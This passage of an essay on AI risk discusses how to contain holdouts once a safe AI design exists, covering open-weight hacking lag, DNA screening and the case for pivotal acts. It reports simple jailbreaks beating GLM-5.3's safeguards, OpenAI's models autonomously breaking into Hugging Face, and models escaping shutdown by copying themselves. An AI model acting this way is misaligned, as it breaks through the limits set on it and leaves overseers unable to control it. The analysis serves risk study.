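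The proof covers only systems that follow the design, but politicians may hear that scientists have "solved" AI safety and miss that condition. A government might also adopt only part of the design and assume that it is fully protected. Negotiators could guard against these mistakes by having scientists from both countries jointly publish an explanation of what the proof assumes and how systems it doesn't cover could fail. The agreement would be at risk if leaders started citing the proof as a reason to relax limits on those systems.

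A safe design also leaves countries with a reason to race, because the first to have a safe superintelligence might still dominate the others. A proof that the system benefits people may not reassure a rival that doubts its own citizens are included. Sharing the benefits would help. If the parties gave each other access to their best systems, so that coming second was worth 60 instead of 20, the gain from accelerating would fall from 8 to 4, and careful development would be stable even with c = 5. Plan A includes a similar promise that everyone in the world could use the AI that the two countries train.

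## Limiting the damage from those who still refuse

Even if most governments and companies adopt the safe design and inspectors find most of the hidden chips, a few holdouts may remain, such as an army with its own chip factories or a criminal group running a published model on rented servers. The harm they do depends on how capable their systems are, how long after the safe ones those systems appear, and whether attack is easier than defence in the field the holdouts choose.

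Say holdouts make 100 serious attempts at harm in a year, and defenders with safe AI stop each one with a probability of 99%. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Most societies could tolerate an attack that shuts down a hospital's computers for a week. But if a successful attack meant a virus that kills a billion people, defenders would have to stop 99.99% of attempts to keep the yearly chance of disaster at 1%.

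### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Nuclear weapons turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass.

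Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no institution can reliably settle disputes over vital interests between states, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered badly for it themselves. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be sure it is false.

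Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability. The AI examples in the last column are not his.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's illustration | Example from the adoption problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people are enough | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | A fanatic with a published model |
| 2a | Powerful actors gain by doing something devastating | Nuclear weapons that reward whoever strikes first | Two states racing to superintelligence |
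| 2b | Many people each gain from a slightly harmful act, and the harm adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real thing | Slightly too obliging machines that leave people enfeebled |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that its well-meaning users overlook | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | A false assumption in the safe design's own proof |

A Type 1 technology need not be easy to use. Bostrom imagines a world where a team of five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year. Most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a germ that kills billions after a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years.

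Bostrom considers four remedies. Stopping all technological development is unrealistic and would be a catastrophe in itself, but people can try to develop protective technologies before the dangerous ones. Changing people's motives would achieve surprisingly little against a Type 1 threat. Nobody knows how many malicious people a new technology would need to cause devastation. If the number could lie anywhere in a range of four powers of ten, each equally likely, then halving the number of such people removes only

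log₁₀ 2 / 4 ≈ 7.5 percentage points

of the risk. Bostrom's own estimate is a reduction of 5 or 10%.

That leaves much stronger policing and much stronger global governance. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, would carry out mass destruction whatever the punishment. To stop them all, a state would have to notice preparations as they happened. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI monitors the recordings, and officers step in when it flags something suspicious. At $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1% of world output. Global governance would also be needed, because a pandemic could start in a single country that declined to monitor its citizens.

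Bostrom concedes that such a system could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority hunt down people who live differently. A world government captured by a bad ideology might never permit the experiments that would show people a better way. Since the system would take years to build and a new danger might give only days of warning, one compromise is to build it in advance and leave it mostly switched off. But the next government could still switch it on. Bostrom doesn't say whether the benefits outweigh these dangers.

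The case for watching everybody to prevent an AI catastrophe is weak as long as causing one requires something scarce. Governments can monitor large clusters of chips and the companies that make DNA to order, and leave everybody else alone. Bostrom himself recommends targeted measures of this kind for biology. The case for watching everybody would be much stronger if a dangerous system could run on a laptop.

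### How many months defenders have

The more hopeful view is that many safe systems can contain a few unsafe ones. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in "My techno-optimism" (2023) for speeding up technologies that favour defence, to make the world safer without anybody having to control it. If safe systems come first and run on most of the world's chips, their owners can find and fix weaknesses before a holdout exploits them.

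Nobody can measure that head start yet, because there is no provably safe frontier system. The nearest substitute is how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. Closed models aren't provably safe, but their developers can monitor users, ban them and withdraw a model. Once a developer publishes the weights, it permanently loses those options, and users can remove any remaining safeguards.

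Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far open-weight models lag behind frontier models at hacking. One test is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI in October, reached a similar figure. The latest estimate, in AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), is that the gap has broadly held. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November, did about as well on three new simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June.

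The gap in general ability is shorter. Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December. Defenders should therefore plan on a gap of roughly three months for most abilities and four to seven months for hacking.

These figures count from a closed model's release, so defenders who get access before release have longer. Defenders have no time if somebody steals a closed model's weights. AISI also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so the true lag may be a little shorter than it measured.

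Even short delays in publishing a model's weights are worth having, because they give defenders more time to fix flaws the model could exploit. As an invented example, suppose defenders take two months to find and fix a flaw, and the share of machines without the fix then halves every month. If an open-weight model that can exploit the flaw arrives six months after defenders start work, about 6% of machines are still exposed. If it arrives after three months, 50% are. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the Chinese company Z.ai held back the weights of its GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August and gave selected security partners access. In the example, two more weeks would cut the number of exposed machines by about 30%.

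### Software, where defenders can go first

The hopeful view suits software best, because defenders know their own code and can copy a repair to millions of machines at almost no cost. In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated attacks without human help, and gave trusted defenders access. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser that April, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) partly credits better techniques for steering models and filtering out their false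 reports, so access to a strong model is not enough by itself.

The head start lasted less than five months. GLM-5.3 can also build complete attacks, and in simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this comparison. But CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI, had already found that safeguards didn't stop the previous version, GLM-5.2, from helping to develop attacks.

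Published fixes can also help attackers by showing where the flaws were. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox fixes, and it turned 8 of them into working attacks. It also built 8 complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public.

Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether an amateur could do this with an open-weight model. Mozilla had been publishing some fixes before it shipped them to users. Working only from what was public when each version came out, GLM-5.3 defeated all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack would have let the attacker read files on the computer of anyone who visited the attacker's web page. Each cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours, although the researchers had spent over $100,000 on the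 whole project. They spent a similar amount on Google's Chrome and failed to break it.

Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, which is still slower than an attack that takes 12 hours. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep a fix private until they can ship it. They don't say whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall.

*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes "Black October", a rush of critical vulnerabilities that by late October had overstretched the specialists who respond to attacks. Lambert sees much of this as a sign that the system was working, since more people were finding and fixing flaws. Lambert expects the number of discoveries to keep rising for a long time before it levels off.

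The discovery of new software flaws should level off eventually, because a program contains a limited number of them and a proof can rule out whole classes. Defenders will therefore probably be able to protect a browser with a large security team, but they may well fail to protect an old hospital server that nobody updates, and holdouts can choose their targets. The clearest sign of failure would be a rising share of attacks that come before a fix. If that happened, defenders would need earlier access to new models, faster updates or both.

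### Biology, where one release may be enough

Protecting people from a new disease takes longer than patching software. Regulators approved the first COVID-19 vaccine about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. That was extraordinarily fast for a vaccine, but 11 months is still longer than any current estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. Defences against an engineered disease therefore have to exist before a dangerous model does.

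People disagree about how close AI is to helping an amateur make such a disease. On the "Virology Capabilities Test" (Götting and colleagues, 2025), which asks about practical laboratory problems, expert virologists averaged 22% in their own specialities and OpenAI's o3 model scored 44%. "Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology" (2026) tested whether AI helps people do the work itself, in a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. About 5% of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 7% of those who had only the internet. This is reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but they are now far behind the frontier. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, which came out a year later, blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models.

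Laboratory skill matters because defence works in layers. Suppose five groups a year try to make a pandemic virus. Screening of DNA orders stops 90% of them, and 90% of the rest fail in the laboratory, so each group has a 1% chance of success. The chance of at least one release is then about 5% a year. If AI coaching cut the laboratory failures to 50%, it would be

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23% a year.

Screening would have to stop 98% of the groups, instead of 90%, to bring the risk back down to where it was.

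DNA synthesis companies screen orders by comparing each one with a list of dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is. This screening has had serious gaps. In a test that Kevin Esvelt's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. AI can also redesign a toxin so that it no longer resembles anything on the list. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that such redesigns had got past screening software. The team warned the software's makers before publishing, and the improved tools caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. But these tools protect people only if every supplier installs them. Bostrom would go further and have a few closely monitored companies provide all DNA synthesis, instead of letting anybody buy a machine.

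Other measures limit the damage after a germ is released. Protective equipment works even against a germ that nobody has seen before. For $1.5 billion, a country could buy a $30 reusable respirator for each of 50 million essential workers, who could then keep power, water and food supplies running. Laboratories can also look for unfamiliar genetic material in sewage to find outbreaks earlier. If infections double every five days, an outbreak found 30 days earlier is six doublings smaller, or 1/64 the size.

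With enough such measures, Bostrom's single release might cause a local outbreak instead of a global disaster. But attackers currently have the advantage in biology. Governments can check their progress with drills. If a harmless test order gets through, or respirators take weeks to reach the people who need them, the defences aren't ready.

### Persuasion, where the harm builds slowly

"The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence" (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 language models in political conversations with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and could make a small open-weight model about as persuasive as a much larger closed one, so having more advanced models gives defenders little protection against persuasion. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make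 them less accurate. A safe system that is forbidden to mislead people may therefore lose arguments to a holdout's system that can lie.

But AI can also argue people out of false beliefs. In a 2024 *Science* study by Thomas Costello and colleagues, people discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with a chatbot. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. Propaganda also has to reach an audience, which gives other people time to notice and answer it. A society can usually recover from a bad argument, so persuasion of the public looks less like a black ball than biology does. The worse danger is probably that an AI persuades one well-placed person, such as an engineer who can copy a frontier model's weights. Companies can protect against that by requiring two people to approve anything irreversible.

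### Whether to publish the weights

In November 2026 Russell warned that open-weight models could within a year pose a threat comparable to giving weapons to billions of people. According to Daily Baltic, his reason was that users could strip out the safeguards and use the models to create biological weapons. His forecast is plausible, because whatever the best closed models can do by the summer of 2027, open ones will probably be able to do by the end of that year, if not before. The comparison exaggerates how many people would do harm, since most have no wish to and no laboratory, but if one in a million of a billion users did, that would be a thousand people.

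There is also a good case for openness. Outsiders can study a published model's inner workings, and AISI's own researchers rely on this for some of their safety work. Hospitals and banks can run such a model without sending private data to a foreign company. If only a few companies held the best models, they would have great power over everyone else. In Gan's model, sharing research also slows the race between labs. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) discusses an open letter from the summer of 2026 that argued for the importance of open-weight models.

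Openness can also help defenders directly. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, who says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can.

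*Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026) argues that the dispute distracts from a more urgent threat, AI that improves itself inside frontier labs. It reasons that current open-weight models aren't capable enough to do this and that their users lack the chips. The writer discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models. The argument is fairly strong for loss of control, but it doesn't address the risk of someone using a model to make a virus, which needs far less computing.

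The evidence from the three fields suggests that the decision to publish a model should depend on what it can do. If defenders can repair the weaknesses it could exploit, as in software, the developer can publish after giving them a head start, and can lengthen the delay if repairs are going slowly. If no delay is long enough, as with a model that could guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus, nobody should publish it until stronger defences exist. This rule would have to bind every capable developer, because once one of them publishes such a model, anyone can get it. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can reduce the risk only at certain chokepoints.

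### Planning for an incident

Some attacks will succeed anyway, but a plan can keep them from spreading. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had detected an autonomous attack, and OpenAI disclosed days later that its own models were responsible. Frontier developers could shorten that delay by keeping a shared emergency line and searching their records as soon as a victim calls. Hospitals, banks and power companies need offline backups and staff who have practised working without computers.

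Someone also needs to be able to stop the attacking system. Russell considers a universal shutdown mechanism for AI agents necessary but difficult. It would need a cryptographic code that a dangerous model could not decipher, disable or escape by copying itself. A holdout building their own system would leave the mechanism out, so it would work best on systems that had escaped from careful developers. To stop a holdout's system, defenders would have to cut off the computers running it.

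### Using the first safe superintelligence to stop everyone else

Defence has to succeed every year, and even a small yearly risk of failure adds up over a century. Some people conclude that the first group with a safe superintelligence should use it to stop anyone else from building an unsafe one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, made the best-known version of this argument in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (2022). He argues that if one careful group holds back, a less careful one will build a dangerous system soon afterwards, so the careful group has to take some action large enough to prevent that, which he calls a pivotal act. His deliberately crude example is destroying all the world's graphics chips. A safe design strengthens the argument because it removes the fear that the system carrying out the act would run out of control. Bostrom allows that, as far as the vulnerable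 world hypothesis is concerned, one dominant superpower could stabilise the world by imposing its rules on everybody else.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, had already objected to such plans earlier that year, in an essay on "pivotal act" intentions. Critch argued that a lab with a plan of this kind frightens other labs and governments, which makes cooperation harder long before anybody could carry the plan out. The RAND game of two countries racing to AGI shows how much this could matter. With a good safe design, accelerating gained a country only 8, less than the shared danger of 10, so both could afford to be careful. That assumed that coming second was worth 20. If the winner means to disarm the loser by force, coming second might be worth −50. The gain from accelerating is then

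(0.5 − 0.4) × (100 + 50) = 15,

and the prisoner's dilemma returns. Both countries would race even though a safe design existed, and each would have a reason to attack the other's data centres before it was too late. This is the Type 2a vulnerability in Bostrom's scheme, and the plan to protect the world would have created it.

The plan would also give one group power that nobody could check. A company or government able to shut down every rival's computers could also shut down its critics' computers, and nobody could enforce a promise to stop at dangerous AI. The safe design offers less protection against this than it seems to. If the AI serves everybody's preferences, as Russell intends, it might refuse to impose one group's will on billions of people who object. A group that wanted to go ahead would then have to change the design, and would become a holdout itself. If the AI serves only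 its owner, it will obey, and the world's safety will depend on the owner's character.

Yudkowsky's argument is strongest if attack has a lasting advantage over defense and a holdout is only months from building unsafe AI. Even then, somebody has to decide whether the emergency is real, and the group that stands to gain the most power is the worst judge. Governments could agree beforehand on which body may order a shutdown, what evidence it needs, and how many countries must consent, then let that body use safe AI systems to help. This would be slower than acting alone, and a veto could block a necessary shutdown. But countries would have less reason to race, because one that came second would still have a vote.
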